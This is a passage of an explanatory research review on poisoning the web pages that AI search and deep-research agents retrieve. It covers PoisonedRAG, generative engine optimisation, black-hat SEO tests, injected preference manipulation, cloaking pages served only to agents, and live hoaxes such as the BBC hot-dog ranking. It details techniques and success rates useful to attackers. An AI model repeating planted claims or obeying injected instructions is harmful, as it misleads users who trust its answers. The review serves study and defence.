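# How outsiders plant false or slanted content in the web pages that AI agents retrieve

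## How a web agent gathers evidence, and who can write what it reads

A web agent is a language model that runs its own web searches, reads the results, and then answers a question or acts on what it has read. ChatGPT's search function and the AI answers in Google Search both work this way. A deep-research agent is slower and more thorough, running many searches for a single question and writing a long report with citations. People ask these systems the questions they used to type into a search engine, about products, medicines, investments or politics, and they may never open the pages the agent reads.

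Those pages come from the open web, where anyone can publish, and many of the most visited sites let members of the public add text. A company that wants its product recommended, or a state that wants its account of a war repeated, can try to influence an agent without changing the model, by putting text where the agent is likely to find it. A planted page (researchers mostly write "poisoned page") is one that somebody published or altered to change what an agent says. Its text may be false, or accurate but slanted. The attempt's success depends on whether a search returns the text and what the model then does with it.

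### From question to answer

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. From that question, the model writes several related queries and runs them at the same time, a step Google calls query fan-out. The queries might be "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn".

According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT also rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, and it may send more specific ones after looking at the first results. What it reads early on therefore helps determine what it searches for next. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. The first query is a general one about CCR8 immunotherapy, and a later one names CHS-114, a drug candidate that the researcher never mentioned.

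For each query, the search service returns a ranked list of pages, each with a snippet of about 25 words. The agent can open the pages, but often it gets only the snippets. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that the three open-source deep-research systems it studied (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) see only the snippets of Reddit threads by default, because Reddit blocks the simple page requests they send. Even when an agent fetches a page, the writing model rarely receives all of it. Co-STORM merges the text it collects in each turn and cuts it to 1,000 words. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of the report.

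The model then writes its answer and attaches citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Peking University, divides the process into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report generation. Planning includes the loop just described, in which the agent uses what it has read to choose its next search. Luo, Chen and colleagues also caution against taking the citations as proof. They quote a 2023 measurement in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in generative search engines' answers. Those systems were much older, but more accurate citations would not solve the problem, because an accurate citation can still lead to a planted page.

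The search engine decides which pages get onto the list. Ranking generally depends on how well a page matches the query, which other sites link to it, its site's reputation, and how recent it is. In its public description of its ranking systems, Google gives links from other prominent websites as an example of a sign that information is trustworthy, and also lists usability as a factor. Google tells website owners that its AI features are rooted in its core ranking and quality systems, and that a page can appear in these features only if Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet.

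All this favours established pages, which have had years to collect links and usually sit on sites with a reputation. Recency can help a new page where the subject is changing quickly, and so can a lack of competition in what researchers call data voids, topics on which hardly any reliable pages exist. Elsewhere, a new page starts far down the rankings. Zhang and colleagues point out that getting a page retrieved is hard enough to sustain a search engine optimisation (SEO) industry of more than $80 billion a year, which shapes pages and links so that they rank higher.

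### What an outsider can change

Experiments are easier to compare when we know how much power each one gives the attacker. Luo and colleagues sort attackers into levels of power and count how many of the 34 primary studies in their survey assume each level. They count a few studies at two levels.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing; the failure arises without an attacker, as with invented references | 1 |
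| C1 | Publish pages of their own | 23 |
| C2 | Edit or comment on existing pages that belong to others | 3 |
| C3 | Occupy a slot in the search results, for example through an advertisement or a compromised search tool | 2 |
| C4 | Submit requests to the agent as its user | 5 |
| C5 | Watch the agent's queries or network traffic | 2 |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as the search service or the crawler | 0 |

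The outsider who plants content works at C1 or C2. C3 is a much stronger assumption, but it is convenient for experiments because a page inserted straight into the results is certain to reach the model. The other attackers are users, eavesdroppers and suppliers, who pose different problems.

C1 and C2 differ in how the planted text gets its search ranking. Someone who publishes a new page has to get that page ranked. Someone who adds a comment to a popular Reddit thread, or a sentence to a Wikipedia article, benefits from the page's existing ranking, and a filter that rejects unfamiliar websites will not block the addition. However, moderators and other editors can remove it. Luo and colleagues claim that one edit to an already retrieved page is more effective than many new pages. That is plausible, but the experiment they base it on, by Zhang and colleagues, tested only additions to existing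 pages and did not compare them with new pages.

The outsider does not know which model will read the text, what instructions its developer has given it, or how the user will phrase the question. They know even less about the queries the agent will derive from that question. They do not control the ranking, but they can use an ordinary search engine to see which pages tend to come up for a topic.

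*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of what agents cite on political questions an outsider could have written. The researchers wrote 20 closed questions about policy and ideology and asked each one about nine Japanese and five American parties, for a total of 280 questions. On 4 September 2025 they put each question five times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, and collected 4,200 answers. They sorted the cited sources by how hard it would be to publish there. Party websites had their own classes. Universities and governments counted as high-barrier sources, and news media and other companies as medium. The low-barrier class included platforms such as Reddit and X, and sites such as personal blogs, whose owners can publish what they like.

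For GPT-5 on the Japanese questions, 7.2% of citations went to low-barrier sources. For Gemini, the share was 19.9% on the Japanese questions and 30.9% on the American ones. Mochizuki and colleagues summarise this as approximately 30%, which fits Gemini on the American questions but is about four times the GPT-5 figure for Japan. On the American questions, the other shares they give for GPT-5 leave at most 7.9% for low-barrier sources and rival parties' sites combined. A fairer summary is roughly 7% to 31%, depending on the model and the country. Low-barrier sources include personal blogs, which only their owners can edit, so this range is not quite the share of pages that a stranger could edit. An outsider can start a blog, but then has to get it ranked.

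For the small Libertarian and Constitution parties in the United States, the models other than GPT-5 drew around 40% of their citations from low-barrier sources, so outsiders seem to have more opportunity where there is less official and press coverage. However, Mochizuki and colleagues also used software to compare the meaning of sentences in each answer with those in the cited pages, and low-barrier pages were overrepresented among the weak matches. The models cited these pages but followed their content less closely. Nobody planted content in this study, so it measures the opportunity to do so. It also covers a single subject area and models that their makers have since replaced, so the shares may well be different today.

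### From placement to mention

Planted text has to pass through several stages before it benefits its author. The first is placement, which means the text appears on a public page and stays there. The second is exposure, which means the agent's search returns the text. The agent's answer may then cite the page (citation), and it may name whatever the text promotes (mention).

Zhang and colleagues recorded exposure, citation and mention separately for every run of their experiment, which simulated the effect of a short comment on a popular page. They never saw a mention without exposure, and so could write:

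P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure)

In a hypothetical case, if an agent's searches return a planted page in 20 of 100 runs, and the answer names the product in half of those 20, the mention rate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

The formula is this short only because the promoted products and companies were fictitious. The general formula adds a second term, P(no exposure) × P(mention given no exposure), for the times when the model names the product or company without seeing the planted text. That term is zero for an invented name but not for a real brand, so an experimenter testing a real brand has to run the same questions without the planted text to measure it.

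The first factor, exposure, includes placement. If a moderator deletes the comment within the hour, or the search engine never indexes the new page, exposure is zero however persuasive the text is. Citation is not in the formula because an answer can cite a planted page without naming the product. A mention is also weaker than a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues counted any report that named the product as a success on this measure, so a report that named it only to warn against it would also count.

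Many of the most alarming figures in this field are estimates of how often an attack succeeds once the planted content is in front of the agent. Luo and colleagues describe one such test, SafeSearch, in which Dong and colleagues added a single unreliable website, written by a language model, to otherwise real search results. Across 300 test cases, the highest attack success rate (the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) was 90.5%. SearchGEO, a comparison of 13 search-connected models, also puts the manipulated content in front of the model. This design works well for comparing models because each one is given the same evidence, but it doesn't measure how often an outsider could get a page into the search results. If an outsider could do that for only 2 out of 100 relevant questions, the success rate across all 100 would be below 2%, even if the attack worked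 90.5% of the time once the page appeared.

Even that multiplication is a bit too simple, because the second factor can depend on how the page reaches the agent. An agent that searches many times reads a lot of other material, which may dilute the effect of one planted page. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues, Breadcrumbing, that found this dilution for a single page. It also found that success rose significantly when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every query, which is far more than most outsiders could manage. Luo and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to state what the attacker can do and knows, since success rates are otherwise not comparable. In their count, 19 of the 34 studies used offline or simulated collections of pages, and none ran a full poisoning test on a commercial deep-research product.

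### How this differs from other kinds of poisoning

Training-data poisoning targets the data a developer uses to train a model. If it works, it changes the model itself, so the effect can show up in answers that involve no search and can last until somebody retrains the model. A planted page works only in runs where a search returns it, and stops working when the page disappears. The same page could in principle do both, if a developer's crawler collected it for training, but the two routes call for different measurements and defences.

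Prompt injection more closely resembles planting false or slanted content. The attacker hides instructions in a page, hoping the model will obey them as though they came from the user or the developer. A planted claim contains no instructions and only asserts something, such as that a certain restaurant is the best in town. This matters for defence because the main approach to prompt injection is to keep instructions apart from data, by marking outside text or by training the model to ignore commands in it. Luo and colleagues point out that a research agent is meant to draw conclusions from data, so a planted claim gives such a defence nothing to act on.

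Research on planted claims began with closed document stores. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for the passages most similar to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) added five false passages for each target question to a store of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. Google's PaLM 2, a model since superseded, then gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer to 97 of 100 test questions.

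The five planted passages were a tiny fraction of the 2.7 million available. But the program gave the model only five passages per question, and about 96% of those were planted.

Zou and colleagues explain the result by two conditions, which correspond to the two factors above. The program must retrieve the text, and the text must lead the model to the wrong answer. In their comparison runs, texts that only repeated the question took all five places every time but produced the wrong answer in 3% of cases, since they contained no false claim. False passages without the question took a little under half of the places and produced the wrong answer in 69% of cases. Texts with an explicit instruction to give the wrong answer reached 62% on the same questions, partly because the program retrieved them less often than the full attack texts.

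Very little of the 97% result applies to the open web. Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write to the store, citing an earlier estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They also assumed that the attacker knew the question's exact wording, since each planted text repeated it. A web agent writes its own queries, so an outsider knows the topic at best. The agent also searches repeatedly, which can reduce a single page's influence, or increase it if the page affects later searches. Its results come from a commercial search engine, which ranks pages by links and reputation as well as similarity to the question.

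## Whether black-hat search optimisation works on AI search

Black-hat SEO means breaking a search engine's rules to make a page rank higher, and it has a long record of working. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining poisoned SERP*, reports that in 2010 the security firm Websense found malicious links in the top 100 results of 22.4% of the Google searches it tracked. An outsider might expect the same tricks to get a web agent to retrieve a planted page.

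Chen, Hong and colleagues tested black-hat search optimisation on real AI search products in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (ACM Web Conference 2026). AI search stopped over 99.78% of traditional attacks, but two of seven techniques designed for AI search doubled the manipulation rate compared with a baseline. These findings come from separate experiments with different baselines, so we can't simply combine the two numbers.

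### Traditional attacks on nine products

Chen and colleagues chose ten products, five commercial (ChatGPT's search, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity and Komo) and five open-source (Open WebUI, Khoj, STORM, Perplexica and GPT Researcher). They dropped AI Overviews from the tests because they could not get it to appear reliably.

To collect attacks that had already worked on Google, they searched it for 11,800 keywords, of which 2,499 related to illegal content and the rest were trending terms. They kept the top 50 results for each and used classifiers to find five kinds of black-hat site:

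- Semantic confusion mixes copied legitimate text with illicit promotion.
- Redirection abuses a reputable site to forward visitors somewhere else.
- Cloaking gives the search engine's crawler a different page from the one people see.
- Keyword stuffing fills a page with popular search terms.
- Link farms are networks of poor sites that link to one another.

This produced 1,602 query-site pairs, from which the researchers took 200 of each kind. Hand checks confirmed 99 of 100 sites that the classifiers had flagged for redirection, but only 77 of 100 flagged for semantic confusion, so some of the 1,000 test cases are probably not black-hat sites.

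Each product received each query three times, for 27,000 requests in total. An attack could fail at three stages.

| Stage | The attack fails if | Share stopped, of attacks reaching the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The product decides not to search | 15.7% |
| Retrieval | The product searches, but the site is not in its results | 98.2% |
| Summarising | The site is in the results, but the answer does not cite it | 85.2% |

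Multiplying the shares of attacks that got through each stage (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148) gives about 0.22%, which matches a block rate of 99.78%. Across 27,000 requests, that is about 60 answers citing a black-hat site. ChatGPT cited none, and keyword stuffing failed on every product. The rates for Perplexity imply that about 0.6% of attacks got through. Komo did worst. It stopped 83.0% of semantic confusion attacks and then 73.5% of the rest, apparently at retrieval and summarising, which would let up to 4.5% through.

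Much of this resilience came from ChatGPT not searching, rather than from recognising manipulation. It ran no search for 75.8% of the queries. In 30.6% of those cases it refused on safety grounds. In the other 69.4%, which made up more than half of all queries, it treated the bare keywords as a statement rather than something to look up. Both behaviours would give less protection to someone asking which camera to buy.

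The retrieval figure has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues picked sites that ranked in Google's top 50 for a particular phrase. The AI products then searched with reworded queries, often through other search services, and an agent typically reads far fewer than 50 results. A harmless page in fortieth place would often have dropped out too. The study doesn't measure how many ordinary pages from the same Google positions were retrieved, so it can't separate filtering from this effect. I read the 99.78% as showing that success on Google seldom carries over to AI search.

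There are also signs of filtering. Across the nine products, illicit sites made up 4.89% of the references retrieved and 0.92% of those in the answers. Highly ranked domains' share of ChatGPT's references was nearly 50% larger than their share on Google. Chen and colleagues warn that this preference for highly ranked domains also helps attackers who hack an established site or post comments on it. The models tested were old, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, so current rates may be higher or lower.

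### How query rewriting helps and hinders an attacker

A black-hat page often targets one exact search phrase. Eight of the ten products clearly rewrite the user's question, so that phrase may never reach the search engine. When Chen and colleagues ran the rewritten queries on Google, 98.16% no longer returned the black-hat site. The site appeared less than 10% of the time even when rewriting had changed no more than about a tenth of the text, and 0.48% of the time when it had changed more than half.

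These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Search results change from day to day, and the researchers reported all 1,602 sites to Google, which may have removed some of them. The researchers don't describe a control in which they resubmitted the original queries unchanged.

Query rewriting also gives attackers an opportunity, because a model working from fixed instructions tends to reword similar questions in similar ways. An attacker who can guess the usual rewordings can write a page that matches several of them.

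In the first version of *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), of ETH Zürich, reported evidence that Microsoft's Bing Copilot searches predictably. They asked Copilot about popular films, recipes, people and similar topics. For most questions, it repeatedly searched for the same terms and got the same pages. In half of the searches, it also read at least one page that Bing ranked below tenth place, so a planted page would not always need to reach the first page of results. These were simple "tell me about" questions. A deep-research agent should be harder to predict, because its later searches depend on what it has already read.

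### Pages written for the model

The idea of writing pages for AI answers is older than the Chen study. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term generative engine optimisation and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. For each question they took the top five Google results, had a language model rewrite one of them, and gave all five to GPT-3.5 to answer from. Their main measure was how much of the answer rested on the rewritten source:

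visibility = Σ (words in a sentence citing the source × e^(−position / number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

The exponential term gives more weight to sentences near the top. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the five sources in an answer added up to 100%, which makes the average score 20. Unmodified pages scored 19.3. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%, and the widely repeated claim that GEO improves visibility by "up to 40%" comes from this result. Adding statistics gave 25.2. Keyword stuffing gave 17.7, slightly worse than leaving the page alone. In a smaller test on Perplexity, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

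This score does not depend on whether the additions are true. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting model adds a "70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and jobs. Invented figures could presumably help a planted page in the same way.

The experiment also guaranteed that the model would read the page, so it didn't measure whether AI search would find it. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes testing on a fixed set of documents, as this experiment did, as the standard way to compare GEO methods. Kong, Wang and Jin (2026) built a benchmark to address this gap in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* They published original and rewritten pages for 80 fictional brands on the live web for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to find.

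Chen and colleagues' second experiment also used live pages. They put up 450 blog sites, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product. They used each of the seven techniques on 50 sites, semantic confusion on another 50, and unoptimised text on the remaining 50. They asked each AI search tool for recommendations ten times and told it to search only the researchers' domain. The ChatGPT and Gemini models refused to open the pages, which left seven tools.

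The paper reports each technique's share of all successes, not its success rate. We can work out possible counts from these shares. For Perplexity's answers, for example, shares of 12.5%, 25% and 37.5% fit one, two and three of eight successes. The table adds up the smallest whole-number counts that fit each of the seven products. The true counts for any product could be multiples of these.

| Stage the technique exploits | Type of page | Times retrieved | Times in the answer |
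|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unoptimised | 114 | 51 |
| Older black-hat method | Semantic confusion | 14 | 2 |
| Understanding | Text matching likely rewritten queries | 199 | 72 |
| Retrieval | Shorter segments of text | 214 | 95 |
| Retrieval | Extra layer of subheadings | 134 | 72 |
| Retrieval | More images | 74 | 34 |
| Retrieval | Links among the test sites | 74 | 33 |
| Summarising | Question-and-answer format | 84 | 39 |
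| Summarising | Text kept closer to the topic | 56 | 25 |

On these counts, the claim of doubling is roughly right for shorter segments, which were retrieved and appeared in answers 1.9 times as often as unoptimised pages. Matching the rewritten queries gave 1.7 times as many retrievals but only 1.4 times as many appearances in answers. However, shorter segments did worse than unoptimised text on STORM, and query matching did worse on Perplexica. Four of the seven techniques did worse overall than no optimisation, although each did better on at least one product.

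Some of the counts are very small. If Perplexity's total really was eight, pages with shorter segments made three of those appearances and unoptimised pages made none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The query-matching pages may also have had an unusual advantage, because the model that generated the guesses, GPT-4o mini, also ran inside the open-source products, at least in the first experiment.

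The larger limitation is that the test sites competed only with one another. The experiment can show which kind of page a product tends to choose among these 450 sites, but not how often it would choose an adapted page over the rest of the web. For illustration, an adapted technique that doubled the 0.22% success rate from the first experiment would succeed 0.44% of the time, or less than once in 200 attempts, but nobody has measured whether adaptation has that effect.

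Chen and colleagues say that they had contacted, or were contacting, the providers of all nine products. They report no replies.

### If every site owner joins in

In the final version of their paper, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) studied preference manipulation, in which text on a web page leads a model to favour one product over its rivals. They published pages for fictitious cameras on their own domain and asked Bing Copilot to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended a fictitious camera 34.0% of the time without manipulation and 59.4% of the time with it, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

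Most of these attacks were prompt injections, although greeting the model and praising the product was sometimes enough. The researchers also named their own domain in the question, so they assumed that the AI search would find their pages. In one exception, they put an instruction in a footnote on their lab's GitHub page, which already ranked well, and asked about the lab in general terms. Copilot and Perplexity both repeated the planted claim that the GitHub page was the most reliable source about the lab.

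Nestaas and colleagues disclosed their results in March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and changed Bing to reduce it.

They argue that the attacks create a prisoner's dilemma, in which every site owner has a reason to attack but all end up worse off when they do. In an invented example, two shops compete for 100 customers. If neither attacks, each gets 50. If only one attacks, it gets 80 but spends the equivalent of 10 customers on the attack. If both attack, the answers become so poor that 20 customers leave, so each shop gets 40 and still has the expense of attacking.

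| | Shop B abstains | Shop B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A abstains** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| **Shop A attacks** | A 70, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by attacking, whether B refrains (70 instead of 50) or attacks (30 instead of 20). The same holds for B, so both attack and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither had attacked.

This is a true dilemma only if attacking benefits an owner whatever the others do. Nestaas and colleagues say it did when they asked each system to choose among four products and varied the number of attackers, but their chart seems to show exceptions. It gives four numbers for each system, apparently the change in how often an owner's product is recommended when that owner becomes the first, second, third or fourth attacker. For Copilot these are 0.00, +0.32, +0.28 and −0.16. For Claude 3 Opus, reached through Perplexity, they are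 −0.05, +0.17, −0.07 and −0.99. If that reading is right, the last honest owner did better by staying honest, and by a wide margin with Claude. This would fit the researchers' remark that Claude often refused to recommend anything when it met several attacks, since a lone clean page would then stand out.

The first attacker's gain also depends on whether we count recommendations of its own camera or of its rivals'. Copilot recommended all the fictitious cameras when nobody attacked, so an attack couldn't get the attacker's camera recommended more often, but it did push rivals' cameras out of the answer.

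Sources do not necessarily all lose when they all optimise. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five sources at once, the top-ranked source lost 30.3% of its visibility and the fifth-ranked gained 115.1%, so the owner of the fifth page would have no reason to want everyone to stop. However, their visibility scores always add up to 100%, so the experiment could not have detected a loss shared by all. Nestaas and colleagues could detect a shared loss, but they mostly used prompt injections, which can lead a model to treat the content as suspicious. It is still unknown whether many competing planted claims, with no instructions in them, would do the same damage.

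Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on its cost. In the example, an attack that cost the equivalent of 25 customers would be profitable only if the other shop did not attack, and one that cost the equivalent of 35 would never be profitable. Rewriting a web page is cheap, which favours the pessimistic version unless search engines punish offenders heavily.

Site owners also compete month after month. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this as a repeated game in which one owner's attack can provoke attacks in return. Suppose the shops in the table above each respond to a single attack by attacking forever. The first attacker gains 20 customers once, then loses 20 in every later month. A shop has reason to hold back if 20δ/(1 − δ) is at least 20, where δ is the value it gives next month relative to this one. This is true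 when δ ≥ 0.5, meaning the shop cares at least half as much about next month as about this one.

In Hu's model, a defence that lowers the success rate of attacks from very high to moderate can sometimes make them more attractive. At a very high rate, two attackers often both succeed, which ruins the answers for everyone, and the attacks may cost more to develop. At a moderate rate, an attack still brings gains with less of that damage, so attackers may have less reason to hold back.

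The hopeful part of the analysis assumes that owners can see what their rivals do. Hu acknowledges that in practice they see only signs such as rankings, citations and traffic, and treats full visibility as the best case for cooperation. The hopeful part also assumes that participants want to stay in the market. A scammer with a disposable website, or a state promoting its account of a war, loses little if AI recommendations for cameras become useless.

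### Showing agents a different page

Cloaking began as a way to deceive search engines, but a site can also use it directly on agents. The site sends the agent a page with planted text and shows a harmless page to a person who follows the citation. This is worrying because users would naturally check an answer by opening its source.

SPLX, which sells AI security, built test sites that served one page to ordinary browsers and another to ChatGPT, Perplexity and OpenAI's Atlas browser. It says the method reliably changed what these tools read. According to The Hacker News (2025), the sites needed only a trivial check of the user agent string, the text a browser or crawler sends to identify itself. SPLX did not measure exposure to such pages in this demonstration.

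*A Whole New World* (2025), which explores a parallel web visible only to AI agents, lists other signals that cloaking sites use, including the visitor's network address and whether it runs the page's scripts. Checking the identification that a visitor's browser sends may be becoming less useful, because many browsing agents run on an ordinary Chromium-based browser and send its generic identification, according to *FP-Agent* (2026), and some never announce themselves as agents.

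Agents may still be recognisable. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combined the timing of requests, details of the network connection and behaviour on the page, and told agents, crawlers and humans apart with 100% accuracy. The test covered six agent frameworks on one site, so accuracy on the open web could well be lower. The method was meant to help website owners block unwanted scraping, but a dishonest owner could use the same signals to decide which visitors see the planted page. An agent that reads only search snippets never visits the site, so the owner has to fool the search engine's crawler instead, as in the older form of cloaking.

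## Live tests with invented facts on new web pages

Some people have put invented facts on the open web and checked whether AI products picked them up. Their pages competed with everyone else's, unlike the sites in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, which competed only with one another.

In the best-known case, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, posted a joke ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists on his personal website in February 2026. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that did not exist, and filled the other places with invented people and real colleagues who had given permission. Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, a Scientific American podcast, that his site gets little traffic. Within 24 hours of the post, Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking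 as fact.

According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini reproduced Germain's text almost word for word, both in its own app and in the AI Overviews on Google's search page. ChatGPT also repeated the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, perhaps because it was more discerning or only because it was slower. The demonstration used one page on one subject, so it doesn't establish a success rate.

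Attempts to repeat the hot-dog test had mixed results. Germain also wrote a page about traffic police who were supposedly famous for hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described a sergeant in Portland who directed traffic with hoops. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that put her first in a later hot-dog contest in Paris, but the AI product she tried (Germain couldn't remember which) still named Germain as champion. He thought this was mainly because the BBC article and a few blog posts had repeated his claim, although the BBC article said it was false.

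When Gizmodo checked, Google and ChatGPT no longer repeated the hot-dog story about Germain. Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed for real data, dismissed the story as coming from a single misleading or humorous source. Gizmodo concluded that the companies had updated their products, but the web had also changed, since searches could now return articles about the hoax. The hula-hooping page had attracted less attention and still worked when Pierre-Louis tried it, which suggests that the new coverage mattered more than any general fix. This is weak evidence, though, because the two checks were on different days.

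### Ten products and a made-up concept

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. The Fudan University team began in March 2026 by putting 120 questions to ten AI search products and recording 17,211 citations. Four of the products (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and one the researchers call "Google AI") mainly serve the English-language web, and the other six, including ByteDance's Doubao, are Chinese. Each product's 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. Six to ten of each product's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish, though the cited pages were not necessarily user-generated.

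For each product, the researchers chose the most-cited site on which they were able to publish. Because the products' preferences overlapped, this gave nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. In April they posted one article per site on each of three topics, 27 articles in all:

- the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented piece of space engineering
- whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, a real debate with plenty of existing coverage
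- an invented ergonomic keyboard

The articles contained made-up names and figures that the researchers could recognise in an answer. Before posting the articles, they checked that no product could give specific information about the two inventions or repeat the planted details. They then asked every product five questions on each topic every day for a week.

Of the 1,004 answers, 176 (17.5%) cited one of the posts and 75 (7.5%) repeated a planted detail. The table shows how many answers cited a post, out of a maximum of 35 for each product and topic. The day of first citation follows from the number of answers the researchers counted for each product.

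| Product | Concept | Day concept first cited | Programmers | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubao | 30 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Wenxin | 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Google AI | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 13 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 0 | never | 10 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | never | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **129** | | **16** | **31** |

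Eight of the ten products cited the made-up concept within a week, but only three cited the posts about programmers and three cited the keyboard. ChatGPT, Grok and Google AI cited nothing on the last two topics.

The percentages in the paper are higher than these counts would give because Liu and colleagues started counting, for each product and topic, on the day of the first citation, which leaves out every product that never cited the posts. On that basis, 62.9% of answers about the concept cited a post, as did 18.8% of those about programmers and 36.4% of those about the keyboard. Over the whole week and all ten products, the shares are roughly 38%, 5% and 9%, if the few missing answers were spread evenly. These lower shares are a better guide to an outsider's overall chances, since the paper's percentages measure how reliably a product keeps citing a post once it has found it.

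The assistants sometimes cited a post without using its content. Once Doubao began citing posts about the concept, it repeated a planted detail in 23 of 35 answers, and Grok did so in 17 of 32. Perplexity cited the posts in 13 answers but repeated none of the details. On the other two topics combined, at most nine answers contained a planted detail. These counts include any sceptical answers that quoted an invented figure.

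Some products picked up new pages quickly. The team paid a generative engine optimisation firm $14 to promote an invented research technique, and the firm put up 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated planted details. This was a single purchase, so it shows only that the service can work.

Removal was slower to take effect. The researchers deleted their 27 articles after the eleventh day, but Doubao kept citing the concept posts from day 12 until the test ended on day 15. The researchers suggest cached copies or slow updates to the search index as likely reasons. A planted page can keep influencing answers for at least a few days after a moderator removes it.

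### How far data voids explain the results

The obvious explanation for the gap between the concept and the debate about programmers is the data void, a topic with almost no existing pages. A new page there has little to outrank, and the agent finds no other account to compare it with. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* applies the idea to chatbots and cites Google's statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. Many of those were probably new wordings of familiar questions, so the share that leads to a data void must be smaller.

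This explanation fits much of what happened. Germain's first page had no competition, but Notopoulos's page competed with his and with the articles about it. The concept existed only in the researchers' posts, while many pages already covered the debate about programmers. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues published posts about ten more invented topics on three sites that had worked well in the main test. Answers cited posts on nine of the topics within two days. Across all ten, 680 of 2,100 answers (32.4%) cited a post and 604 repeated a planted detail.

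The keyboard result is harder to explain, because the keyboard was just as fictitious as the concept. The difference may come from the questions. The researchers asked for the concept's definition, its uses and comparisons, but for the keyboard they asked what would suit a particular situation, how the options compared and what to buy. An AI product given such a question may well search for ergonomic keyboards in general and find plenty of real ones with reviews, even though the invented name had no existing coverage.

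The follow-up gives this reading some support. Among its three consumer goods, a smart door latch drew citations from three of the ten AI products, a toy from four and a scented storage box from none. The other topics, including shops, a theme park and a television programme, each drew citations from five to eight. Ten topics are too few to settle the matter. Liu and colleagues do not name a cause for the differences in their main test, because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together. They think the storage box failed because the products misread its name or changed it, which would have led them to search for a different name.

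Qwen never cited the concept, but it cited the keyboard in 20 answers and the posts about programmers in 10, which is the reverse of what we would expect from a data void. DeepSeek cited nothing in the main test or the follow-up. The topics were the same for every product, so a lack of competing pages can't explain the differences between them.

Part of the reason is probably that the products rely on different sites. Liu and colleagues compared the products in pairs, using the 20 sites each product cited most. On average, only about a fifth of the sites on the two lists combined appeared on both. Sites belonging to Doubao's parent company received 25.9% of Doubao's citations, 13.5 times their share of the other products' citations. A void can help a page only with products whose search covers the page's site.

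Another experiment tested the choice of site more directly. The researchers wrote a pair of articles about each of five little-known travel destinations, and published one on a site that AI products often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five cases, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before any product used one. On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 posts drew no citation within a week.

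That is surprising because Germain needed only one page on a personal site. Search engines may already have been familiar with his site, and real travel destinations have at least some existing coverage, but we can't tell from either test which difference mattered. Planting content seems to be much easier when there are no competing pages, but a search still may not return the planted page.

On Sohu, an often-cited site, 20 posts led to only about five times as many citations as one post. The researchers counted 24 citations across the ten products with one post about an invented device, and 128 with 20 posts about another. They used a different invented device for each number of posts, so some of the increase may come from the devices themselves.

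A data void can also exist where there are many pages but few are independent. Gizmodo reports that Germain found searches for hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and for companies selling gold retirement accounts produced AI answers based on press releases for the companies they recommended. He also found an AI answer repeating a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. These examples matter more than the hot-dog one, but Germain was looking for bad answers, so his examples can't be used to estimate how often such answers occur.

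### From harmless inventions to subjects that matter

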